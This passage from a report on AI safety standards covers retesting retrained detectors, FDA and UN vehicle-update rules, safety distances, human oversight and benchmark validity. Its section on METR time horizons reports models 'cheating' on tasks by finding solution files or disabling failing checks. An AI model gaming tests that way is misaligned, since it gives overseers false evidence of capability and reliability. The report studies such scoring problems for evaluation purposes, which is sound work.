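For the seldom-entered cell, that means another 6,000 staged entries, or 100 hours. For a claim of one miss in 10,000, it means 30,000 entries, or 500 hours. A firm that retrains every three months would spend 2,000 hours a year on the second test, roughly one person's full-time job. It could replay recorded entries instead, which takes much less time, but if it keeps adjusting the detector until it passes the same recordings, each pass is weaker evidence than the last.

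A full retest can also fail to reveal an important change if it measures only the overall miss rate. In an invented example, version 3.2 of a detector misses one entry in 10,000 at any hour, and one entry in ten happens at night. After retraining, version 3.3 misses one in 20,000 by day but four in 10,000 at night. Its overall rate is 0.85 in 10,000, so the detector has improved on average but is four times as likely to miss an entry during the night shift.

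A test of 30,000 entries with the usual mix would include 3,000 at night. On average, version 3.3 would miss about 1.2 of those and version 3.2 about 0.3, a difference too small to rely on. With 30,000 night entries, the averages would be 12 and 3, and the firm would almost certainly notice. The older rule forces a retest, but the retest catches this fault only if the test plan treats night as a separate condition and includes enough night entries.

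### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of medical devices use a predetermined change control plan to seek approval for certain changes before they make them. In December 2022, Congress gave these plans a legal basis for all kinds of devices. The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding, and makers don't have to have a plan. The agency has already authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes, according to Healthcare Dive.

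The maker writes the plan in three parts and submits it with the application for the device. The first part lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of scanner. These changes must be few, testable and within the device's intended use. The second part is a protocol for making and testing each change. In slides on an earlier edition of the guidance, the FDA recommends that the protocol cover how the maker will collect data and lock away the test set, how it will retrain, what targets the new version must reach, and how it will release the update and inform users. The third part assesses the benefits and risks. It compares the device after each change with the original and considers all the changes together, to guard against small losses that each look harmless but add up.

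Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can retrain the model, run the agreed tests and, if the new version meets the targets, release it without another application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a change needs a new submission if it is not in the plan or fails its acceptance criteria. Changing the plan itself generally needs one too.

The slides give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as sensitivity (the share of lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20 percent faster and statistically equivalent to the original can go straight to users. The maker has to apply again to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug.

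A similar plan for the factory's detector would stop version 3.3 only if the plan set a separate target for night. With a single overall target of one miss in 10,000, the new version would pass and no regulator would review it before release. The reviewer therefore has to think of the night shift when approving the plan, perhaps years before the retraining that makes it matter. The plan does make the firm commit to its targets before it has results to defend.

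The FDA's approach also covers devices that update themselves automatically, which TR 5469's classification excludes. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of an edition that has since been replaced, covers both automatic and manual updates. Written targets matter more when updates are automatic, because there may be no engineer to notice an odd result.

### Vehicle updates

UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, requires carmakers to have a system for managing vehicle software updates, which an approval authority checks and certifies for a limited period. For each update, the maker must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, whether any of those functions have type approval, whether the maker sought approval for the update, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation (*UN Regulation No 156*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021).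 The maker must also assess whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle.

Each type-approved system can carry an identifier that links its software to its approval. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, where the identifier starts with "RX79", for UN Regulation 79, followed by the maker's number for that software version. If the car doesn't store these identifiers, the maker has to declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever they change. One document on the amended version of R156, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *UN R156*, proposes dropping this repeated declaration as redundant.

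The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* identifies ISO 24089, which covers software update engineering for road vehicles, as the closest standard to the regulation. ISO 24089 sets requirements for organisations and projects that prepare and distribute updates. Because it covers the updating process, it does not limit how many pedestrians a new model may miss.

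In the factory example, these rules would stop anyone from installing version 3.3 and still calling it 3.2, and the owner could see which version was running. The firm would also have to admit that the old test results no longer covered the detector. Whether the new tests revealed the fault at night would again depend on what they tested. If the factory added a night shift without changing the software, the update rules would not apply.

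### Monitoring after release

The EU AI Act addresses both kinds of change. Makers of high-risk systems must have a written monitoring plan, collect information on how the systems perform in use, and evaluate whether they still comply. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan. It must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to a summary on Mondaq. The European committee JTC 21 is working on standards to support the Act, including for monitoring after release.

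The Act takes a similar approach to the FDA's. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the maker specified in advance and included in the first conformity assessment do not count as a substantial modification. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

The amendments also removed AI-enabled machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission is to write the relevant requirements into EU machinery law so that they apply from August 2028. The monitoring duty for a detector like the factory's therefore depends on rules the Commission has not yet adopted.

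Monitoring in a single factory would catch a camera that a forklift had knocked sideways, but probably not the fault in version 3.3. With 10,000 entries a year, 1,000 of them at night, the new version would miss one person at night every two and a half years on average. Most misses would hurt nobody, so they would go unrecorded unless a second device, such as a light curtain, logged every entry that the detector missed.

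If 200 similar factories reported to the firm, it would expect 80 night misses a year from version 3.3, compared with 20 from version 3.2. It could spot the difference within months if a standard made every factory count misses the same way. The firm should also track signals that don't depend on knowing the right answer, such as light levels and the detector's scores. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data gave early warning in hospitals, where outcomes sometimes took weeks to arrive.

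### Continuous compliance

Some researchers want approval to depend on continued evidence. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* criticises device rules that rely on one validation followed by periodic checks, because this approach assumes that a system stays stable if its surroundings do. In *ARC-2*, a company preprint about robots, Eide and Holt (2026) propose that a system complies as long as its current state stays within an agreed distance of a certified region. They concede that nobody can measure this distance as a single number, so an operator has to monitor several substitutes, such as error rates and sensor readings.

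Their most useful distinction is between a machine whose performance has changed and a certificate that no longer matches the conditions of use. If the detector's performance drops, the operator should restrict or retest it. If the factory has changed, the operator should renew the certification, even if the detector works as before. They also want regulators to consider the worst confirmed behaviour instead of the average, and to include every confirmed failure in the next certification test, so that the firm could not overlook the night shift again.

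A safety case can work in a similar way if its author attaches a measurable indicator to each assumption, as UL 4600 requires. The factory's safety case might assume that at most one entry in ten happens at night. With version 3.3, the overall miss rate exceeds one in 10,000 if more than one entry in seven happens at night. Counting entries by hour would show that the assumption had failed, possibly years before anyone was hurt.

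### Models that someone else can change

Some firms don't hold a copy of the model they use. They send data to another company's online service and receive the answers. The provider can replace the model overnight, and the firm that built it into a product (the integrator) may notice only that the answers have changed. The integrator can't start an impact analysis if it doesn't know the model has changed.

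The integrator needs version pinning, meaning that the provider keeps a named version available and unchanged. It also needs enough notice to test the replacement before the provider withdraws the old version.

The rules above mostly place duties on the maker of the finished product. UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to track their software, and the FDA's plan covers changes the device maker intends to make. The EU AI Act also covers suppliers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date for firms that build on them, and the maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. If a firm modifies a system enough to become its legal provider, the amended Act generally requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes. But these duties don't set a notice period or require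 a supplier to keep an old version running, so the product maker has to negotiate both in its contract.

An integrator can detect some silent changes itself. It could send the same 500 recorded pictures to the service every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. A shift beyond the normal variation would show that something had changed, but not whether night performance was worse. The factory could then rely on its light curtain until someone had retested the detector. Eide and Holt suggest also checking version hashes, which are short codes computed from a model's files. But an integrator without the files has to trust the provider's hash, and systems that keep learning or retrieve outside documents have no stable hash to check. For those systems, they recommend agreeing in advance on a permitted range of change, as in the FDA's plan.

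Keeping the same model version may still not be enough for AI agents, which use a model to carry out multi-step tasks and often keep notes between sessions. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that agents can become less reliable even when the model's parameters are frozen, because the stored notes drift. A safety claim about an agent would therefore have to specify its memory as well as its model version, and the firm would need to retest the agent as the memory grew.

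## How do standards treat the people who work with the system?

The factory's safety claim also depends on what people do, such as how fast a worker walks toward the arm, whether a technician restarts it while a colleague is still inside the fence, and whether a guard is watching the camera picture, ready to press the stop button. Standards give people three roles, which one person can hold in a single shift: someone to protect, a user whose mistakes the designer must expect, and a supervisor whose attention counts as a safeguard.

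Machinery standards treat people's own care as the last safeguard. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) summarises the three levels of risk reduction in ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety. The designer first makes the machine inherently safer, then adds protective devices, and then gives users information, such as warning signs. Information comes last because it works only if people read it and act on it.

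### How far away is far enough

ISO 13855, whose title also begins *Safety of machinery*, sets the distance between a safeguard and the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from the safeguard's trigger until the danger has stopped. D (written DDS in the standard) allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the safeguard before triggering it. Z covers factors like measurement errors and weakening brakes.

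K is 1.6 metres per second for someone walking. If the arm stops within half a second, the person covers 0.8 metres, so the detection zone must begin at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus the margins D and Z. If the network needs another 0.2 seconds to process the picture, the distance grows by 0.32 metres. An update that makes the detector slower can therefore invalidate the floor layout even if the detector misses nobody.

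A manufacturer can calculate T or measure it, and Pilz notes that someone who measures it uses the highest of ten readings. This method suits a brake, which takes about the same time on every stop. A learned detector may take longer on some scenes than others, for instance because it recognises a crouching worker only after several frames. If one entry in twenty gets a slow response, there is a 60 percent chance that ten measurements will include no slow responses.

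The distance also grows when the danger moves. Suppose a driverless truck approaches a worker at one metre per second, keeps going at that speed for 0.2 seconds while its controls react, and then brakes evenly to a stop over 0.3 seconds. It travels 0.35 metres, which the designer must add to the worker's 0.8. An extra 0.2 seconds of processing now adds 0.52 metres, because the truck and the worker both keep moving.

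The formula converts a delay into a distance, but it does not account for a detector that never reacts, for which no distance is enough. ISO 13855 addresses this by requiring safeguards to detect access in time, and it defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone. For a light curtain, the test piece can be a rod of a certain thickness. Any thicker object also breaks a beam, so a test with one rod covers every arm and leg. Testing a learned detector with a mannequin gives no such assurance, because a network that recognises the mannequin may still miss a worker in a hooded coat.

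The standard covers some camera systems, but the ones it lists detect a break in a known pattern or measure depth with two cameras, and neither method requires recognizing a person by appearance.

ISO 13855 applies to people aged 14 and over and does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at four metres per second covers two metres in the half second the arm takes to stop. A safety claim that relies on the standard's formula should state these conditions, since the formula does not cover a worker who trips toward the arm.

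### Robots that may touch people

Standards for particular machines take precedence over general ones such as ISO 13855. The standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose two parts came out in new editions in February 2025. The second part, on installed robots, now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people.

In that second part, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be shown to be collaborative. The same arm might carry a box of tissues in one factory and a hot metal bolt in another, and a certificate for the arm would not show which use was safe.

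The standard includes two ways to protect someone near a moving robot arm. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows, stops or changes course to keep its distance, which depends on detecting the person. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person but not hard enough to injure them. According to *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ISO/TS 15066 tabulates limits for the force, pressure and energy that the human body can take.

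Force limiting is much easier for an outside checker to test. The checker can press a measuring device against the arm and compare the reading with the limit, and the result does not depend on a camera recognising anyone. But the arm must be slow or light, and its tool must be blunt. In the 2025 edition, the annex on separation distances sets requirements, while the annexes on contact limits and on validating force-limited applications only give guidance.

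The series covers workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people inside are working adults. According to the catalogue entry (ISO, 2025), it also excludes medical uses, service robots open to the public, and the hazards that arise when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform. A detector's meeting the standard in a factory would be little evidence that it works in a hospital corridor, where the people include children and patients with walking frames.

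### Mistakes that the designer must expect

ISO 13855 also addresses a foreseeable mistake, a technician restarting the arm too early. If a person's whole body can fit inside the danger area, the designer must add protection against an unexpected restart and position the safeguard so that no one inside can reach around it to the restart button.

Medical devices need a different approach because many mistakes come from users misunderstanding the device. IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, requires the firm to describe the users and their workplaces, identify situations where a mistake could cause harm, and evaluate the design with users during development and again at the end. A maker of chest-scan software might worry that radiologists will read "no findings" as "healthy" when the software has rejected a blurred scan. If several make this mistake in testing, the firm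 should change the display instead of blaming the radiologists.

These tests are good at finding confusions but poor at showing that confusions are rare. With 15 users, the firm has about a 79 percent chance of seeing a mistake that one user in ten would make. If all 15 succeed, the firm can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 18 percent of similar users would fail.

The National Academies committee describes how researchers can learn what users believe about a system. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, people use what looks like a working system while a hidden person operates it. In a "think aloud" study, they say what they are thinking as they work. The researchers then look for situations in which users misunderstand the system, and they redesign the display to correct the misunderstanding. The committee expects this to take several rounds.

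Retraining could undo some of that work. A radiologist who has learned that the software performs poorly on scans of scarred lungs will check those scans carefully, but after an update the software may perform poorly on something else. The impact analysis for a new version should therefore cover what users have come to expect, as well as any change in scores.

An interface can also pass a usability test when the user accepts a wrong answer. If the display clearly reports "no tumour" and the radiologist understands it, the interface passes even if the patient has a tumour.

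### The driver in the risk calculation

ISO 26262 takes the driver's abilities into account when it rates a car's hazards. One of its three ratings is controllability, which *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes as the driver's capacity to prevent an injury by reacting in time. The classes run from C0, for events that drivers can generally control, to C3, for events that are difficult or impossible to control.

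The controllability rating can change the grade substantially. A fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation gets the top ratings of 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. At C3 the total is 10 and the function gets the strictest grade, ASIL D. At C1 the total is 8 and the grade is only ASIL B, although the hardware and software are the same and only the assumption about the driver differs.

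The driver's state also affects the rating of the hands-off driving feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed. They rated controllability at 2, which gave a total of 6, so the feature needed no special care under ISO 26262. If the driver were asleep, controllability would be 3 and the total 7, which is ASIL A.

A carmaker can test such an assumption. If 29 representative drivers all avoid the accident in a simulator or on a track, the carmaker can be 95 percent confident that at least nine in ten similar drivers would. Showing the same for 99 in 100 takes about 300 drivers. Making the drivers representative is hard, because a volunteer who knows she is in an experiment probably watches the road more closely than someone driving the same commute for the hundredth time.

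Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work at the driverless-truck firm Torc Robotics, address vehicles with no driver. They propose supplementing controllability with two other measures. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to pass control to a backup system and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. "Predictability" is how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do before they must commit to an action, such as stepping off the kerb.

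They want transferability claims to state the driving conditions, type of fault, time allowed and number of trials, and to use the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the raw success rate. They also compare the claims made for the design with what the tests support. A firm may claim that its truck will pull over onto the hard shoulder, but where roadworks block the shoulder, the truck can only stop in its lane. The firm must then qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads.

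This is a clear improvement on counting on a driver who isn't there, and an outsider could repeat the fault tests. But the paper leaves the pass marks to be set for each kind of vehicle and setting, so two firms could report the same class using different pass marks. Predictability is harder to check because it depends on a model of what pedestrians expect, which the designers also have to build.

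### When the car asks for help

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-like roads for long periods without driver input. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) limits the system to 130 kilometres an hour and lets the driver override it at any time.

When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. It must also switch off whatever the driver was watching on the car's screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally stopping by itself. Systems that run faster than 60 kilometres an hour must be able to change lanes during that manoeuvre.

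A driver who needs ten seconds to look up, understand the road and take the wheel travels 361 metres at 130 kilometres an hour, and the car must keep driving safely for all of that distance. The regulation therefore provides for the driver's help without relying on it, and the safety claim depends mainly on whether the car can stop itself safely. A measure such as transferability would be useful here.

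The regulation also requires the car to store data about interactions between the system and the driver. Authorities could collect this data from many cars to learn how often and how quickly real drivers respond, with more confidence than any simulator could give them.

The firm requirement for people outside the car is narrower than "safe around pedestrians". When travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour, the car must avoid a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 kilometres an hour, or 1.4 metres per second. ISO 13855 uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The difference is small, but a claim to protect "a person on foot" therefore covers different walking speeds on the road and in the factory.

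In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A March session report published by GlobalAutoRegs describes the draft rules as relying more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues that showing a car can drive itself doesn't show that an ordinary driver will know how to use it. The federation also wants users to remain free of responsibility while the system is driving.

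### Oversight on paper

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on AI systems, also uses the word "controllability", but to mean that a person or another system can intervene in what the AI is doing. It covers observing the AI's state, handing over control and the cost of doing so. A car with a perfect override button would do well under TS 8200 but could still rate C3 under ISO 26262 if no driver could press the button in time. A glossary for all sectors would need separate terms for the two meanings.

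Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. (Since the 2026 amendments, most of the Act's direct requirements no longer apply to machinery such as the factory's.) For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police. The second check may not catch an error if both people look at the same misleading photograph.

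Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" and catch errors, but it does not set the share of errors they must catch. A firm can show an assessor a stop button and a training manual without showing how many errors its overseers catch. The standards that support the Act would have to define "effectively" in a way an assessor could measure.

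Psychologists have observed automation bias in pilots in simulated cockpits and in doctors reading scans, including experienced ones. Good systems may encourage it partly because they are rarely wrong. Out of 10,000 scans, the invented chest-scan software would mark roughly 9,450 as clear, and only two of those would be wrong. A radiologist who reviews 50 clear scans a day would meet a missed tumour about once in 95 working days, and would be right to agree with the software on all the others.

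A radiologist's ability to find tumours without the software doesn't determine how many of its misses she will catch. If the software misses two tumours in 10,000 people, a radiologist who finds 90 percent unaided and judges every scan afresh would reduce that to 0.2. If she catches only half of the software's misses, one tumour would still be missed, and if she always accepts the software's "clear" result, both would be. The safety claim for the radiologist and software together could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even if the software stays the same.

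It is hard to measure how well readers perform when the software is wrong. In ordinary use, it would take about 150,000 scans to find thirty tumours that the software missed. Researchers can instead build a test set with many software errors, but readers who meet an error every ten minutes will probably be more alert than they would be at work. The National Academies committee calls methods for evaluating whole systems in their real setting "largely a green field".

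### Should an unmeasured person count?

Suppose the factory hires a guard to watch the camera picture and press a stop button when the detector misses a worker. If he takes two seconds to notice the miss and press the button, the worker walks another 3.2 metres, so in a small cell even an attentive guard would be too late. At the claimed rate of one miss in 10,000 entries, he would see about one miss a year and have to stay ready through thousands of uneventful entries in between. He would get even less practice as the detector improved.

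Some engineers would still give credit for human supervision. People notice dangers that nobody wrote into a specification, such as smoke or a colleague shouting, and a test can't list those in advance. Process plants commonly assume, without testing each operator, that a trained operator with enough time will fail to respond to an alarm about one time in ten. IEC 61508 also lets firms claim a failure rate for software based on accepted practice. If a standard gave no credit for human supervision, some useful devices might never reach patients, since neither the software nor the doctor may be good enough alone.

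The last argument is the strongest, but it holds best where the supervisor has time and her own sources of information. A radiologist can order another scan or read the patient's history. The guard and the driver have only seconds, and they see little that the camera doesn't. For them, a standard could encourage supervision but leave it out of the calculation, so that the machine has to meet the target without human help.

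If a maker does want credit for the supervisor, requiring a measurement is not a heavy demand. To show with 95 percent confidence that guards catch at least nine in ten of the detector's misses, the factory could switch off the detector's signal for 29 staged entries, with the arm safely stopped, and check whether the guards press the button in time on all 29. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons among X-ray pictures of real luggage, which measures screeners during ordinary work and keeps them in practice. The factory would have to spread the staged entries over different guards and weeks, without warning, and include the last hours of the night shift.

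## Are tests of machine learning good enough to standardise?

Two laboratories could stage entries to test the same guard and get different results because their methods differ. For example, one might warn him beforehand, or count a late press of the button as a success. A measurement standard prevents this by fixing the quantity to measure, the test material, the procedure, the scoring rule and the way to state the uncertainty. The table shows these five elements for three products, using made-up details.

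| What the standard fixes | Light curtain | Learned detector | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Thinnest object it reliably detects | Share of entries it misses | Harmfulness of its answers |
| Test material | A rod of stated thickness | Staged entries by varied people | A set of prompts |
| Procedure | Pass the rod through the whole zone | Enter upright and crouching, by day and night | Send each prompt with stated settings |
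| Scoring rule | Any pass without a signal is a failure | A stop after half a second is a miss | A person or another model grades each answer |
| Uncertainty | Tolerance of the rod | Confidence limit on the miss rate | Variation between runs, prompts and graders |

There is little to dispute about how to test the light curtain. For the detector, the quantity to measure is just as clear, but choosing suitable test material is difficult because the people in the test have to represent everyone else. For the chatbot, people disagree even about what to measure.

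### Classification and robustness

Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "person" and "empty floor", are the easiest learned components to measure because someone can usually say whether an answer is right. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), technical specification TS 4213, lists controls for a fair test, such as representative data and precautions against test pictures leaking into training. It also defines the common metrics, describes statistical tests for comparing models, and covers reporting.

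The metric matters even in this simple case. If 99 percent of the factory's video frames show an empty floor, a detector that always reports an empty floor is 99 percent accurate and never stops the arm. Macro-averaging, one of the alternatives in TS 4213, gives each category equal weight, so this detector's 100 percent on empty frames and zero on frames with people would average to 50 percent.

The introduction to TS 4213 gives the example of a new model that is 97.8 percent accurate when the best older one is 96.2 percent accurate. On 500 test pictures, that is 489 right answers against 481. If the new model corrected eight of the old one's mistakes and made no new ones, a gap that large would happen by luck alone less than 1 percent of the time. If it corrected 14 and made six new ones, a gap at least that large would happen by luck about 12 percent of the time. The accuracy figures are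 the same in both cases, so a tester also needs to report where the models disagreed.

TS 4213 therefore largely standardises the scoring rule and the statistics, but it doesn't supply test material, so two laboratories could follow it and test the factory's detector on different pictures. ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* is a draft full standard that would replace TS 4213 and cover more kinds of task.

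The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), covers mathematical methods that can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For example, a tool might try to prove that a network's answer is stable for each of 1,000 pictures, succeed for 700, find a counterexample for 100 and run out of time on 200. The true share of stable answers would then be between 70 and 90 percent, and a firm that reported only one of those figures would be deciding how to count the 200 unresolved pictures without saying so. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, is still a draft.

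### Standards for testing whole AI systems

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing more broadly. Part 2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), applies existing software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose methods according to the risks. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including proofs and simulation. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Part 8 covers judging the quality and safety of systems that answer text prompts with text.

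Parts 7 and 8 matter most for chatbots and are the least advanced. *Red teaming*, a page by the German standards body DIN, still listed part 7 in August 2026 as an approved work item, the stage it had reached in April 2025. According to ISO/IEC, part 8 builds on "existing standards" that include part 7, but part 7 doesn't exist yet.

| Document | Subject | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TS 4213 | Classification performance | Published 2022; replacement at the enquiry vote |
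| 24029-2 | Formal methods for robustness | Full standard since 2023 |
| 24029-3 | Statistical methods for robustness | Draft standard, enquiry vote closed |
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Final production |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved work item |
| TS 42119-8 | Quality of prompt-based text systems | Working-group draft |

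MLCommons, the industry association that runs AI benchmarks, says that parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples and that it is contributing to part 8. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. MLCommons wants bodies like ISO to set objectives, and benchmark organisations to turn those into metrics and update them quickly. This division makes sense because a committee might go five years without reviewing a standard, and a benchmark can become useless much sooner if its questions leak into training data. But MLCommons has an interest in this arrangement, which would give it a large role.

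MLCommons supports its case for benchmarks by pointing to car crash tests. In one large market, the share of cars with five-star ratings rose from almost nothing to more than 86 percent over several decades. This shows that carmakers respond to a published test, but accident records are needed to show that the cars protect people better. Few AI benchmarks are backed by comparable data.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a general testing standard, which it plans to submit to SC 42 through the American committee. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a standard that would define terms and help organisations choose suitable tests. It leaves out technical detail because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. NIST also warns that testers can't turn some objectives into testable criteria. By the end of July 2026, NIST had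 released a full draft of a companion standard on documentation, but the testing standard was still an outline.

A week later, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a method for each organisation to build its own assessment from several kinds of test. A custom assessment can fit a hospital or a factory better than an off-the-shelf benchmark can, but a buyer can't easily compare two suppliers that built different assessments.

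### What the government institutes agree on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises a meeting its members held in San Diego in December 2025. They agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, report their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. They left open how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, and whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

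In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers automatically, often with another language model. It recommends that they define what they want to measure, read the test questions to see whether they measure it, and check the automatic grader against human judgements on a sample. It also recommends that they record the model version, the settings and the company serving the model, because the same model can have different capabilities when different companies serve it.

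The same scoring rules should apply to every model, but the prompts may differ, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators can therefore adjust their prompts, as long as they don't use the final test questions to do it. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. With a benchmark of 200 questions, that might leave 50 for the test. A model that got 40 of those right would score 80 percent, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent.

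If a model answered 50 questions ten times each and got the same 40 right every time, the confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions would be as wide as if it had answered each question once. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST has tried out statistical models that often quantify this kind of uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The guidance leaves out much of what a safety claim needs. It does not cover tests of safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, whether it helps people cause harm, or how to interpret results. Many of its practices apply to AI agents, but it leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents. An evaluator could follow every recommendation, obtain a sound score and still not know whether that score supported the developer's safety claim.

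### One model, several scores

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats when it exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, for example by finding a file with the solution or disabling a check that its program fails.

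A model's measured success rate depends on how testers score cheating. If a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 attempts, cheats in 20 and fails in 40, its success rate is 40 percent when cheating counts as failure, 50 percent when the tester discards the attempts with cheating, and 60 percent when cheating counts as success. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a difference of ten percentage points can change the time horizon greatly. METR described its June figures as not robust, and had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only the lowest of the three June figures is within that limit.

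ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of reasoning, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The lower figure is better for comparing models on equal terms. But the higher figure would matter more for judging whether a model lacked a dangerous ability, because people who want to misuse a model won't limit themselves to the standard software.

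The test material can be faulty too. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming on real software projects, were broken. If the broken tasks reject correct solutions, even a perfect model can't score much above 70 percent, and if they accept wrong ones, scores are too high. Repeating the test corrects neither error. OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models are scored on the test, but others can check its estimate by reading the same tasks.

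Keeping test questions private would make broken ones harder to notice, because fewer people could read them. But a model may have seen public questions in training, and a question is more likely to leak when more people can read it. NIST has started an evaluation programme that keeps its test data hidden for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Raza and colleagues would disregard any benchmark whose measured contamination reaches 40 percent.

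Even if the questions are sound and the model is honest, the result depends on how the tester combines repeated attempts. If a model solves a task in 30 percent of attempts, its average score is 30 percent. If the tester gives credit when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 83 percent. If the tester requires most of the five to succeed, the expected score is 16 percent. The right method depends on the claim being tested. For harmful answers, the 83 percent score is the most relevant, because an attacker can keep asking.

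### Does the test measure harm?

Standardising a test is not much use if it lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its makers say it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and they published a checklist for people building new benchmarks. They argue that when a task poorly represents what it is meant to measure, the results can mislead both science and policy.

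One way to check a test's validity is to see whether its scores correlate with scores on tests of the same thing and not with scores on tests of different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks, known as convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 AI benchmarks. If scores on a "safety" benchmark correlated almost perfectly with scores in mathematics, the benchmark might be measuring general ability rather than safety.

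In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they cover, how they quantify risk, and how their scores relate to the real world. Of these, 170 tested only for risks their developers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Pass-or-fail rates were the main or only measure in 166. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. In 143, the model answered isolated prompts instead of holding a conversation. Yu and colleagues caution that their hand-coded counts show trends and are not exact.

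Their main complaint is that these scores give little information about how often people encounter harm. To estimate this better, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They applied this method to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with these results.

| Category | Requests refused | Share of real requests | Unrefused, per million requests |
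|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

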